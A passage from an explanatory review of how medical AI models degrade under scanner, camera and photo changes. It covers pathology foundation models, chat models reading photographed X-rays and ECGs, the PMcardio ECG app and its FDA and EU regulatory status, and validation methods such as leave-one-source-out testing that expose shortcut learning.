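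For most pairs of scanners, the predicted probabilities for the same slides were also systematically higher with one scanner than with the other. Such a shift can change decisions without changing the AUROC. Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for patients with a disease and on −1 for those without it, and the threshold is 0. Sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.5, the AUROC remains 0.92, but sensitivity falls to 69% and specificity rises to 93%. Similarly, the best threshold for the tuberculosis programs that read photographed film changed with the camera.

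More pretraining data did not reliably help. Virchow2, pretrained on 3.1 million slides, was at least as sensitive to the scanner as Virchow, pretrained on 1.5 million. CTransPath, a 2022 model pretrained on just over 30,000, was more consistent than several much larger models. The most stable models were CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were also trained on images paired with text. Thiringer and colleagues attribute this to the variety of CONCH's training material, which included more than a million captioned images from medical publications. But the two models were not among the best at predicting grade or receptor status, and the researchers consider none of the 14 networks robust enough.

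Virchow2 had one of the two highest margins in the tumour test by Grisi and colleagues, yet it was among the weakest models when Thiringer and colleagues compared embeddings across scanners. This may be because tumour and normal tissue look so different that the contrast can outweigh the stain or the scanner, while two breast tumours differ more subtly. Grisi and colleagues saw something similar when they sorted 3,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals by cancer grade. Hospital outweighed grade for the typical biopsy in all four models they tested. A model's robustness on an easy distinction may therefore be a poor guide to its robustness on a subtle one.

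### Chat models and photographed scans

General chat models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini accept pictures, so anyone can send them a phone photo of an X-ray or an ECG. Few tests give a chat model both a clean medical image file and a phone photo of the same image. The closest ones use a different camera, restore the photo first, or simulate the damage.

In *VisionCAD*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) photographed 811 chest X-rays from 500 cases on a monitor, using a Microsoft Azure Kinect camera placed at about the distance at which a radiologist sits. They tested Ark+, a pretrained model for reading chest X-rays, on the photos. Its average AUROC over 14 findings fell from 0.799 on the original files to 0.728 on the raw photos, despite its large-scale pretraining. Restoring the photos with a second network, trained on pairs of original and photographed images, raised the score to 0.788, recovering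 about 85% of the loss.

Li and colleagues also had two chat models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write reports on the X-rays, and scored the findings in the reports with the F-measure. GPT-4.1 scored 35.6% on originals and 34.2% on restored photos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.4% and 41.3%. These small drops are weak evidence of how well the chat models read the images themselves, because the prompts included Ark+'s findings as text. The team did not report the chat models' scores on raw photos, which are what a patient would send.

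*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest large test of damaged images. It tested 40 models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, first with the original image and then with versions damaged by software. The software applied 18 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and motion, each at two strengths. Three radiologists set the strengths so that the mild version left the diagnostic features intact and the strong one made diagnosis difficult but possible. *MedQ-Deg* excluded questions that a model could easily answer from the text alone.

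The table shows accuracy averaged over six question types, weighted equally. The figures for original images are the scores on damaged images plus the published drops.

| Model | Original images | Damaged images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 64.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% | 58.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.5% | 49.6% | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2% | 45.1% | 3.1 |
| Average of all 40 models | 39.6% | 36.6% | 3.0 |

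These drops are modest, though Liu and colleagues call the models' lack of robustness "severe". Averaging the results for the two strengths of damage partly explains the difference, because many models tolerated mild damage but lost accuracy quickly under strong damage. The nine commercial models lost an average of 5.4 points when the software added artefacts to an image, compared with 2.2 points when it changed the image's intensity.

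A phone photo could cause a larger loss. The benchmark mostly imitates faults from making a medical image, such as patient movement or noise in a low-dose scan. None of its five categories covers a tilted picture or an X-ray that fills only part of the frame. Angle and framing caused nearly all of the loss on monitor photos for the purpose-built X-ray classifier that Chong and colleagues tested.

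The models in the table all date from 2025, and newer versions may do better or worse. *CaseScope* (November 2026), a pathology benchmark, already covers Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tests diagnosis, not the effects of image damage.

Tests of chat models on ECGs mostly use clean images drawn by software. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on plotted signals. *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (2026) comes closer to a paired test because it showed GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 1,488 ECGs with and without a grid, but both versions were drawn by software. In the 2024 PhysioNet Challenge, results on software-drawn images were a poor predictor of results on photos.

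Large pretrained models may also have particular trouble with ECGs. According to *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments* (Pham, Ma and colleagues, 2026), most models that combine ECG images with text use image networks designed for everyday pictures. Those networks learned to recognise objects, whereas the information in an ECG lies in the exact shape and position of a thin line. Pham and colleagues pretrained a network on ECG images instead, but they too generated the printouts with software.

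### When a small drop means that the model ignored the image

A chat model can appear robust to a bad photo because it hardly used the photo. If the question mentions a patient's age, symptoms and blood results, the text alone may be enough for a good guess, so damaging the image changes the answer little.

*ECG Mirage* (2026) tested whether four vision-language models, which take both images and text, used the ECG when predicting admission to intensive care. The models received health records along with the patient's own ECG, another patient's ECG or no ECG. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, had a balanced accuracy of 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none, so a phone photo could hardly have lowered its score. However, all three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was getting little from the health records either.

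Large pretrained models vary in how much they rely on images. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested this with Italian clinical questions. Without the correct image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 points, while that of GPT-5-mini and versions of Gemini and Claude fell by only 2.4 to 8.5. On a Japanese radiology examination, *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found that images gave GPT-5.1 no statistically significant benefit and Claude models a modest one, while Gemini 3 Pro benefited more. A fair test of phone photos would therefore include a version of each question with the wrong image or no image. If a model scores the same on every version, the test has not measured how well the model reads photos.

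### Repeated answers as a warning signal

Many chat models don't give users a probability for each diagnosis, so researchers ask the same question several times and see how often the answer changes. Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times and computed

confidence = 1 − H / log K

where K is the number of answer choices and H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree and largest when they are spread evenly. They subtracted accuracy from average confidence and found that the difference grew as the images got worse. The models made more mistakes, but their answers did not become correspondingly less consistent.

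The size of that difference is hard to interpret because this measure of confidence is not the probability of being right. Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, choosing the right answer eight times and the same wrong answer twice. Its accuracy is 80% but its confidence is 64%, so it counts as underconfident even though its answers vary exactly as often as they are wrong. The change from clean to damaged images is better evidence, and it suggests that asking the same model again would not reliably reveal that it had misread a photo.

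*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) found a similar result with a much simpler task, testing four chat models on seven eye charts through their ordinary consumer interfaces. On six of the charts, the models only had to say which way each letter E pointed. They repeated their earlier answers 96% to 100% of the time, but their accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. An estimate based on answers shared between models was a better guide to accuracy, which it tracked almost perfectly. That might not hold for phone photos, where the same glare or tilt could mislead every model in the same way.

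### What scale improves

The best argument for scale is that large pretrained models lose less performance on unfamiliar images than the networks they replaced. Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology models and older networks on eleven simulated image changes, and the pathology models were consistently more robust and generalised better to new data. Kömen and colleagues also found that models with more pretraining data tended to be more robust, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the correlation as 0.69. A trend across 20 models can have many exceptions, so this is compatible with Thiringer and colleagues' finding that a larger model or a newer version isn't always more robust. Asif and Minhas also found diminishing returns from making models larger.

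The best argument against scaling up pretrained models is that the errors that remain are harder to notice. An ECG digitizer that fails on a phone photo may produce a trace that looks nothing like the original. But a pathology model on a new scanner can keep its AUROC while a fixed threshold misses more patients than before, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would see no change.

Some of this can be corrected without a larger model. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) studied images of blood cells and found that a substantial part of the shift looked like a constant offset, as if each scanner added its own fixed amount to every embedding. Rescaling the embeddings separately for each scanner corrects that part. But at a clinic with unusually sick patients, whose average embedding differs for a medical reason, rescaling could remove some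 of that difference too. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) similarly notes that methods for resetting a threshold without labelled images each rely on an assumption that a change of scanner can violate.

Another fix is to train the network further on matched images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does this by teaching the network to give similar embeddings to tiles of the same tissue with different stains or from different scanners. This training needs no diagnoses, but someone has to stain and scan the same tissue several times.

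Training on a few images from the new source may be the easiest option. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested models on slides of soft-tissue tumours. Pretrained models did better than older networks, but even the best lost 6% to 10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a small number of those slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss, with no change to the pretrained network. Gröger and colleagues could run the equivalent test on their skin photos by training each classifier on every type of photo instead of one.

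## A commercial app that reads ECG photos, and what regulators ask for

Doctors already use a commercial app, PMcardio from the Slovak company Powerful Medical, to interpret ECGs they photograph with their phones. The 2024 Challenge entries failed on these kinds of picture. The company's published validation of the photo-reading step used 100 different ECGs. Neither American nor European rules specify which phones, lighting conditions or types of paper damage a maker has to test.

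### From a photo to a heart-attack warning

According to company text reproduced in *PMcardio*, users of the app photograph a 12-lead ECG on paper or on a screen, or upload an existing image. The app recovers the signal and passes it to several AI models. Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG* describes a model for rhythms and intervals, another for how well the heart pumps, and a third, called Queen of Hearts, for heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. The company reports that more than 100,000 clinicians use the app, and that they have analysed more than 2.5 million ECGs, according to Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Digitize*.

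Emergency staff usually recognise such a heart attack, called a STEMI, by a raised ST segment, the part of the ECG trace just after the heartbeat's main spike. Powerful Medical says that half of blocked arteries don't meet the classic criteria and that Queen of Hearts can detect many of these blockages. A false alarm may make a team prepare for an emergency procedure the patient doesn't need, while a missed blockage delays treatment.

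Photo quality can decide which of these happens. Powerful Medical's *The Crucial Role of Image Quality in AI-enabled ECG Digitization and Interpretation* (2025) presents a case in which a poor scan led to a false STEMI alert, which disappeared after better digitization. The company concludes that its software can correct many distortions but not all of them, and that images need a minimum quality. On a separate marketing page, it promises that users can digitize "any ECG" and adds that it means "any" literally, but its *Instructions for Use (IFU) for PMcardio 2.9* (2023) include a section on unsupported formats.

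### Its status in Europe and the United States

In the European Union, Queen of Hearts has a CE mark as a class IIb device, the second-highest of four risk levels. *PMcardio® Core AI ECG Model*, an entry in Beudamed's copy of the EU device register, lists the rhythm model as a class IIb device that is on the market in 16 countries.

In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised Queen of Hearts through its De Novo route. This route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on the American market. The app's other models remain investigational in the United States.

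It is unclear whether American doctors are allowed to use Queen of Hearts on photos. The company's product page invites readers to try it on "any image of a 12-lead ECG", but also says some features may not be available in every region, and doesn't list the inputs the FDA authorised. A hospital would need to check the authorised indications before letting staff photograph printouts with the app.

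### Six thousand images of a hundred ECGs

In *High Precision ECG Digitization Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Anthony Demolder and colleagues, several of them from Powerful Medical, tested the company's digitization program. The program first finds the grid and corrects distortions in the image, then extracts the leads with neural networks. On 6,000 images, the average correlation between recovered and true signals was above 0.91 for every lead (1 would be a perfect match). The signal-to-noise ratio was above 12.5 dB, which means the error had less than 6% of the signal's power, and the root-mean-square error was below 0.10 millivolts. The program failed on 6.62% of leads, mostly in images with severe blur or other heavy damage.

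The preprint of *High Precision ECG Digitization Using Artificial Intelligence* explains that the 6,000 images came from 100 ECGs, which the team altered in various ways to simulate real-world problems. That is 60 images per ECG. If one ECG has faint or overlapping traces, all 60 of its images are likely to be hard to read, so the sixtieth adds much less information than an image of a new patient's ECG would. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

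effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number per ECG, and ρ is the correlation between results on two images of the same ECG. Demolder and colleagues' abstract gives no value for ρ, so the table tries several. The last column treats the 6.62% as a share of images and shows its standard error.

| ρ | Effective number of images | Standard error of the failure rate |
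|---|---|---|
| 0 (images of one ECG have nothing in common) | 6,000 | 0.3 points |
| 0.1 | 870 | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 197 | 1.8 points |
| 1 (all images of one ECG give the same result) | 100 | 2.5 points |

Repeated images of the same ECG are still useful for comparisons, such as measuring how much blur reduces accuracy, because the patient and the heartbeat stay the same. But 6,000 images of 100 ECGs can't represent more patients, machines or page layouts than those 100 ECGs do. If 1% of ECGs show a certain condition, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no example of it, however many times the team photographs each page.

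The averages also mask some very poor results. Ignoring any constant offset, a recovered signal with correlation *r* has an SNR of at most −10 · log₁₀(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.91, that maximum is 7.6 dB, well below the published 12.5 dB. If both published limits describe the worst lead, its results must have varied widely between images. For example, if nine images have a correlation of 0.98 and the tenth has 0.28, the average correlation is 0.91 and the average SNR can reach 12.7 dB.

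The failure rate is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If all twelve leads of an image fail together, 6.62% of images are affected, but if leads fail independently, 56% of images have at least one missing lead. Severe blur usually spoils the whole picture, so the true share is probably closer to 6.62%.

Like the Challenge's SNR scores, these measures don't show whether the ST segment is right. For most leads, the classic criteria require a rise of 0.1 millivolts. The study's upper limit for the average error is also 0.1 millivolts, though most of that error probably falls on the tall spikes.

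### Outside tests and clinical studies

The organisers of the 2024 Challenge ran the best independent test of PMcardio's digitization. Reyna and colleagues explain that they had hoped to compare several existing digitizers with the entries, but some didn't produce a signal, and the owners of others refused to share their code or allow a test. Powerful Medical gave them access to its program, which beat the entries, though its performance varied by image type.

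The organisers gave no scores for PMcardio and promised a deeper analysis in a journal paper. A hospital can't learn much from their result without figures for each capture condition. The best entries scored close to 0 dB on phone photos, so a program could beat them there and still lose a large part of the signal. The company's 12.5 dB can't replace the missing scores, because it comes from different images.

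Several studies have tested Queen of Hearts in patients. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) reports that the app identified STEMIs more accurately than standard triage at three American centres, with far fewer false alarms. Powerful Medical, the company that makes the app, gives a sensitivity of 92% and an 81% reduction in unnecessary activations of the emergency team. The study isn't fully independent, because its lead author, Robert Herman (UTHealth Houston, *Groundbreaking study shows AI benefits in heart attack detection*, 2025), is the company's co-founder and chief medical officer (Powerful Medical, 2025).

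A study that fed the model digital recordings would provide little evidence of how well it reads a photo of a printout that a paramedic takes in an ambulance. The closest study to that situation was at the AZORG hospital in Belgium, where Herman also works as a researcher. It examined the introduction of a "smartphone-based AI platform", with a planned enrollment of 8,000 participants. Powerful Medical lists it as completed.

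The randomised trial DIFOCCULT-3 has recruited patients towards a planned total of 6,000. It compares one-year mortality under the traditional STEMI approach with mortality under an approach that uses AI support to look for blocked arteries. Lower mortality in the AI-supported group would be much stronger evidence of benefit than an SNR. But the trial wouldn't isolate the effect of the camera, because its groups differ in both diagnostic approach and software. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give Queen of Hearts each ECG as a digital file and as a photo, then count how often its output changed.

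### American rules on capture conditions

The FDA's general advice covers the problem fairly well. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use. It also recommends planning how to monitor performance after release and reporting results for relevant subgroups, which can include clinical sites and the equipment that acquired the data. For a photo-reading app, this would mean separate results for different phones, and for paper and monitors. But guidance isn't binding, and a maker can propose another way to show its device is safe and effective.

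The binding requirements are in the "special controls" that the FDA sets for each type of device, and some address capture directly. Innolitics' *CADScor System* lists the controls for a device that estimates the risk of coronary artery disease from heart sounds. The device's label must warn users about anything in how they acquire the sound that could affect the result, explain how to reduce the effect, and state the expected performance in every environment of intended use. A matching rule for ECG photos would require a warning about glare and curled paper, and performance figures for both a dim ambulance and a bright office.

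The FDA has also written controls for devices used by untrained people. Its *De Novo Classification Request for Pulsenmore ES* concerns an ultrasound system that patients use to scan themselves at home. According to Innolitics, the maker must evaluate image quality in a clinical study, and the device checks quality before a scan.

A maker can avoid testing phone photos by excluding them from the intended use. Hodson (2026) reports in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* that Tempus ECG-PH, which is used to detect signs of high pressure in the lung's arteries, is only for diagnostic recordings "collected at a healthcare facility". Another program from the same company is used to detect weak pumping of the heart. Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-Low EF* reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83% for it on more than 15,000 ECGs from four American sites,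 and describes the test patients by age, sex and race. This is solid external validation for clinic recordings, but it would not support using the program on a digitized phone photo.

### European rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to show that a device performs as intended under normal conditions of use. Makers of mobile software such as PMcardio must also take account of the features of the devices it runs on and of outside factors such as varying light. But the regulation doesn't specify how many phones to test, how much to vary the light, or whether to publish separate results for each. The maker proposes the evidence, and for a class IIb device an independent certification company, called a notified body, assesses it.

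The EU's AI Act adds more specific duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, which includes class IIb software. Makers of high-risk systems must test them on data that suit the setting where people will use them. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. They must also state any known circumstances that could affect accuracy, which would include the use of monitor photos if the maker knows they reduce it.

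These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in 2026. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028.

| | FDA | EU Medical Device Regulation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker test on the inputs users will supply? | Recommended in general; binding where special controls require it | Yes, for normal conditions of use, but with no list of conditions | Yes, test data must suit the intended setting |
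| Must it report results by subgroup or device? | Recommended; binding where special controls require it | No general rule for phones or cameras | By group of people where appropriate; no explicit rule for phones |
| Must it watch for drift after release? | Must report serious incidents; wider monitoring is recommended or set case by case | Yes, through continuous surveillance | Yes, throughout the system's lifetime |

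### Watching a model that doesn't change

Powerful Medical describes Queen of Hearts as "locked", which means it doesn't retrain while in use. The same image should therefore always get the same answer. Its accuracy can still drift if the images change. A new phone may sharpen edges more strongly, a hospital may buy printers that produce a paler grid, or staff may start photographing monitors instead of paper.

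Counting missed heart attacks is a slow way to detect a drop in the app's sensitivity. If a hospital sees 200 heart attacks from blocked arteries a year and sensitivity falls from 92% to 86%, the expected number of misses over a year rises from 16 to 28, which is more than chance would normally produce. Over a month, it rises from 1.3 to 2.3, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. If the fault affects only one of ten equally common phone models, a full year of data from that model would include just 20 heart attacks.

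Some warning signs appear much sooner. The app could record, for each phone model and hospital, how often it refuses a photo, how large the grid appears, how much tilt it corrects, and how often it reports a heart attack. A sudden rise in refusals after a phone update would show within days. The maker would then know which photos to compare with the original recordings, though the rise alone wouldn't prove that diagnoses had become worse. An increase in alarms deserves the same attention, because emergency staff who get too many may start to ignore them. *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks* (Yesil, 2026) raises this risk about the app.

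European law requires makers to collect and analyse data on each device throughout its lifetime and, for class IIb devices, to update a safety report at least once a year. That report could include separate figures for each type of phone, though the law doesn't require them.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the maker may want to retrain the model on photos from the new phone. In the United States, this can require a new submission unless the FDA has already approved a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what the maker may change and how it will test each change. *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform* (Hodson, 2026) describes a clearance that lets a company improve its models within set limits. In June 2026, the FDA created a device class for radiological measurement software with such a plan (FDA, 2026). A plan for a photo-reading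 app could let the maker add new phones, provided the retrained model reaches a set score on photos from both new and old phones.

### Checks before the app gives an answer

An app can reject a photo before interpreting it, as Google's eye-screening program did. It can test for blur and glare, look for the grid, and confirm that it has found all twelve lead names. A digitizer can also check the recovered signal, which may reveal errors even when the photo looked fine.

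One such check follows from how an ECG machine calculates the limb leads. At every instant, lead II equals lead I plus lead III. On the standard page these three leads sit in the same column and cover the same 2.5 seconds, so the app can compute

e(t) = I(t) + III(t) − II(t)

and ask for another photo if the result is far from zero. This would catch a lead that had slipped sideways or lost its peaks. It would miss a photo in which the whole grid is 20% too small, because shrinking all three leads equally leaves the sum correct. It would also miss a swap between leads I and III, and it doesn't cover the six chest leads.

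In *VLM-in-the-Loop*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate checker that looks at both the original image and the recovered signal. They tested it on 428 scanned ECGs from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Their own program digitized the scans, and the checker then examined the leads in three stages. Each stage passed along the leads it couldn't resolve.

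| Check | Leads settled, of 5,080 | Approximate time per lead |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard signal-quality indices | 2 (0.04%) | Under 1 second |
| Heartbeat shapes and intervals | 3,904 (76.9%) | 5 seconds |
| Vision-language model | 1,174 (23.1%) | 15 seconds |

The indices measure properties such as how much of the signal's power lies between 5 and 15 hertz. Engineers developed them for signals straight from electrodes, where typical faults include muscle noise and loose contacts. A digitizer may instead draw a clean, plausible line in the wrong place, or read part of the grid as the trace.

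The second stage flags values that seem physically implausible, but some of the values it flags occur in real patients. It flags any PR interval (the delay between the upper and lower chambers' activity) above 200 milliseconds, which defines a common conduction disorder, and any corrected QT interval above 500 milliseconds, which can signal a risk of dangerous rhythms. An app that refused such ECGs would turn away some of the people who most need a diagnosis. Asking for a second photo is safer, because a real abnormality should appear in both.

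The vision-language model received the image, a scoring guide and the results of the other checks. It took 15 seconds per lead, so reading the two or three unsettled leads of a typical ECG one after another would take around 40 seconds. That delay hardly matters for archived ECGs, but it is noticeable when a patient has a suspected heart attack.

### Judging a checker without true signals

The hospital had no digital recordings of the 428 ECGs, so Li and colleagues could not compare any recovered lead with the original signal. This meant they couldn't measure how many bad leads the checker passed, how many good ones it flagged, or whether its corrections made a lead more accurate.

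The headline result, that 98.0% of the output was "Excellent", is based on how little the recovered line jitters, and the digitizer ends with six steps of filtering and smoothing. A smooth line in the wrong place would get the same grade. The vision-language model passed only 37.9% of the images and rated 61.9% borderline. A simple limit on jitter would have passed 91.1%, and a limit on the signal-quality indices would have passed 2.1%. Without the true signals, we can't tell which of these figures is closest to the share of usable ECGs.

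Li and colleagues did have true signals for a second test, in which they used software to draw 200 PTB-XL recordings and then digitized the drawings. The reconstructions had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the true signals and an average SNR of −1.7 dB, which is worse than a flat line would score. The checker still passed 74 of the 200. Those had an average correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the borderline ones, and the checker's AUROC for separating the better half of the reconstructions from the worse half was 0.64. Giving the checker the other checks' results had raised the agreement between its repeated verdicts from 71% to 89%, but the verdicts still weren't a good guide to accuracy.

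Li and colleagues attribute much of the error to a noise floor in the conversion from paper that no method could overcome. But Qasmi and Ali's program scored 25.70 dB on software drawings of PTB-XL recordings, so the information was in the pictures and Li and colleagues' digitizer failed to recover it. A checker built on the noise-floor explanation would report a poor result as unavoidable when a better program or another photo might have fixed it.

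A cardiologist who rated 50 of the hospital's digitized ECGs agreed with the checker on 72% of them. This is some evidence that its ratings reflect visible quality, but a doctor can't tell by looking at a tidy trace that its time scale is 5% wrong. All 428 images were flatbed-quality scans at 300 dots per inch, so the study didn't test the checker on phone photos. To set a refusal threshold, the maker of an app such as PMcardio would need photos from users' own phones paired with digital recordings of the same heartbeats, like the pairs the Norwegian team collected at its hospital.

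## Which tests would have predicted the drops

Developers can often find a drop in performance before release, but only by testing on images that differ from the training images in the same ways a clinic's images will. A random split can't reveal the drop because it puts the same kinds of image in the training and test sets. Chest X-ray models for COVID-19 are the clearest example.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the image collection

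In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took them from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) explains that a network can then get every answer right by recognising the collection, without learning anything about the disease. Random splits keep the same pairing of collection and diagnosis in every fold, so a network that uses this shortcut still scores well in cross-validation.

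DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their uninfected X-rays came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital, and their infected ones from 408 images that others had gathered from journal figures and websites. The network did very well on held-out images from these two collections but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. If they measured performance as AUROC above the chance level of 0.5, a nearly perfect model would have fallen to about 0.75. A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images and poorly elsewhere, although its infected and uninfected patients came from the same region.

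DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find the shortcuts. They first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and, frequently, the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left or right. They then trained a second kind of network to make uninfected X-rays look infected and infected ones look uninfected. This network changed the lungs, as it should, but also the letters and the brightness of the borders.

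The third method was a direct experiment in which the researchers swapped the letters between one infected patient's X-ray and one uninfected patient's. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. When the researchers instead swapped random patches of the same size, only 4 of 1,000 swaps raised the uninfected patient's odds by as much, and none lowered the infected patient's odds by as much.

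### Swapping the collections and hiding the lungs

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested for the same shortcut using two collections, one from Valencia and one assembled from online sources, each with infected and uninfected patients. They trained four networks on infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from the other, then swapped the collections for testing. The table gives the networks' recall for infected patients.

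| Infected / uninfected training images | Recall, same sources | Recall, other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Valencia / Valencia | 0.59–0.71 | 0.57–0.72 |
| Online / online | 0.77–0.87 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Valencia / online | 0.98–1.00 | 0.42–0.80 (reversed) |
| Online / Valencia | 0.84–0.94 | 0.04–0.08 (reversed) |

The networks in the last row missed more than nine in ten infected patients when the collections were reversed. Those in the row above had higher recall, 0.42 to 0.80, but the published precision implies that they also labelled more than nine in ten uninfected patients as infected. Only the networks trained entirely on Valencia images kept their recall on new sources, and their recall had been the lowest to begin with.

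Another test needs no second collection of images. The developer hides the part of each image that shows the disease, then trains and tests the model again. In *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning*, a network trained on one COVID-19 collection had an AUROC above 0.99 even with the lungs removed. The network trained on that collection's original images failed on images from the Valencia collection. Hiding the lungs in the Valencia images made performance much worse, as it should, and the network trained on the original Valencia images could classify images from the other collection.

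Hiding everything except the lungs does not reliably fix the problem. When Dhont and colleagues did this, the networks trained on the online collection still scored high on it and worse on the Valencia images. The shortcut was apparently in the contrast or noise of the whole picture, including the lungs.

These checks find shortcuts, but they wouldn't have predicted the failures on ECG photos. A digitizer can read the actual trace on every scan and still misjudge the scale of a tilted page, so a developer has to test it on tilted pages to predict that error.

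### Scoring each hospital separately

Pooling images from several hospitals can inflate a score even when each hospital supplies both sick and healthy patients. Suppose two hospitals contribute the same number of X-rays, and 30% show pneumonia at one but only 1% at the other. A model that predicted pneumonia only by recognising the hospital would have an AUROC of 0.78, because most of the sick patients come from the first hospital and most of the healthy patients from the second.

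*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech et al., 2018) found this effect in real data. A network trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from both and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled images, higher than the network's at the third hospital.

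The network's AUROC was only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two original hospital systems, so its 0.815 at the new hospital was no worse. The apparent drop of 0.116 arose because the network's ability to tell the hospitals apart had raised the pooled score. The developers could have discovered this without outside images by calculating the AUROC separately for each original hospital system.

The same applies to cameras. If a test set has 80% scans at 12 dB and 20% phone photos at −1 dB, the average is

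0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−1) = 9.4 dB

which looks respectable, although the program does worse than a flat line on every fifth image. A rival program that scored 10 dB on scans and 6 dB on photos would average 9.2 dB, so a developer choosing by the average would reject the one that can read photos. Averaging error power instead of decibels makes the problem easier to see. If all the ECGs have the same signal power, the first program's average error is 30% of it, or 5.2 dB, and the photos account for 83% of that error. But only separate scores show which images cause it.

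### Leaving out a whole source

Leave-one-source-out validation holds out one whole source at a time instead of a random fold. A source can be a hospital, a scanner, a phone or a collection of images. Suppose a developer has ECG images from an office scanner, two phones that photographed paper, and a third phone that photographed a monitor. The developer trains a model on everything except the monitor photos and tests it on those photos, then repeats this with a new model for each of the other three sources.

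The developer must also not use the held-out source for any decision, such as when to stop training or where to set the threshold. If several devices captured the same ECGs, the developer must exclude the test patients from training too, or the model may recognise heartbeats from its training data. After the last round, the developer trains the final model on all the sources.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested how well cross-validation predicts performance at a new source. They used 103,438 ECGs from five collections, stored as digital signals rather than images. They set aside each collection in turn to represent a new hospital and estimated performance from the other four in two ways, using four random folds and leaving out one collection at a time. They then trained a model on all four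 and tested it on the collection they had set aside.

The table shows how much each estimate exceeded the AUROC at the new hospital, averaged over the five repetitions, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Random folds | Leave-one-source-out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (a neural network) | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer (a neural network) | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
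| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) |
| XGBoost (a set of decision trees) | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

Random folds overestimated performance for all four models, while leaving out whole sources gave estimates that were close to right on average. A single estimate can still be far off. With a standard deviation of 0.137, the ResNet's estimate for one new hospital could easily be 0.1 too high or too low. Because there were only five repetitions, even its average error is uncertain by about 0.06. A developer should report the spread between held-out sources along with the mean.

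Leave-one-source-out validation can also be too pessimistic, because each tested model trains on one source fewer than the final model. With only two or three sources, the missing source can be a large part of the data. Adding folds doesn't solve this, since each new fold requires a new source.

Leinonen and colleagues suggest training a network to identify the source of each recording as a quick check of whether the sources differ enough to matter. Their network was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest collection. This shows that a diagnostic model could use differences between sources as a shortcut, but not that it does.

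### The same comparison on medical images

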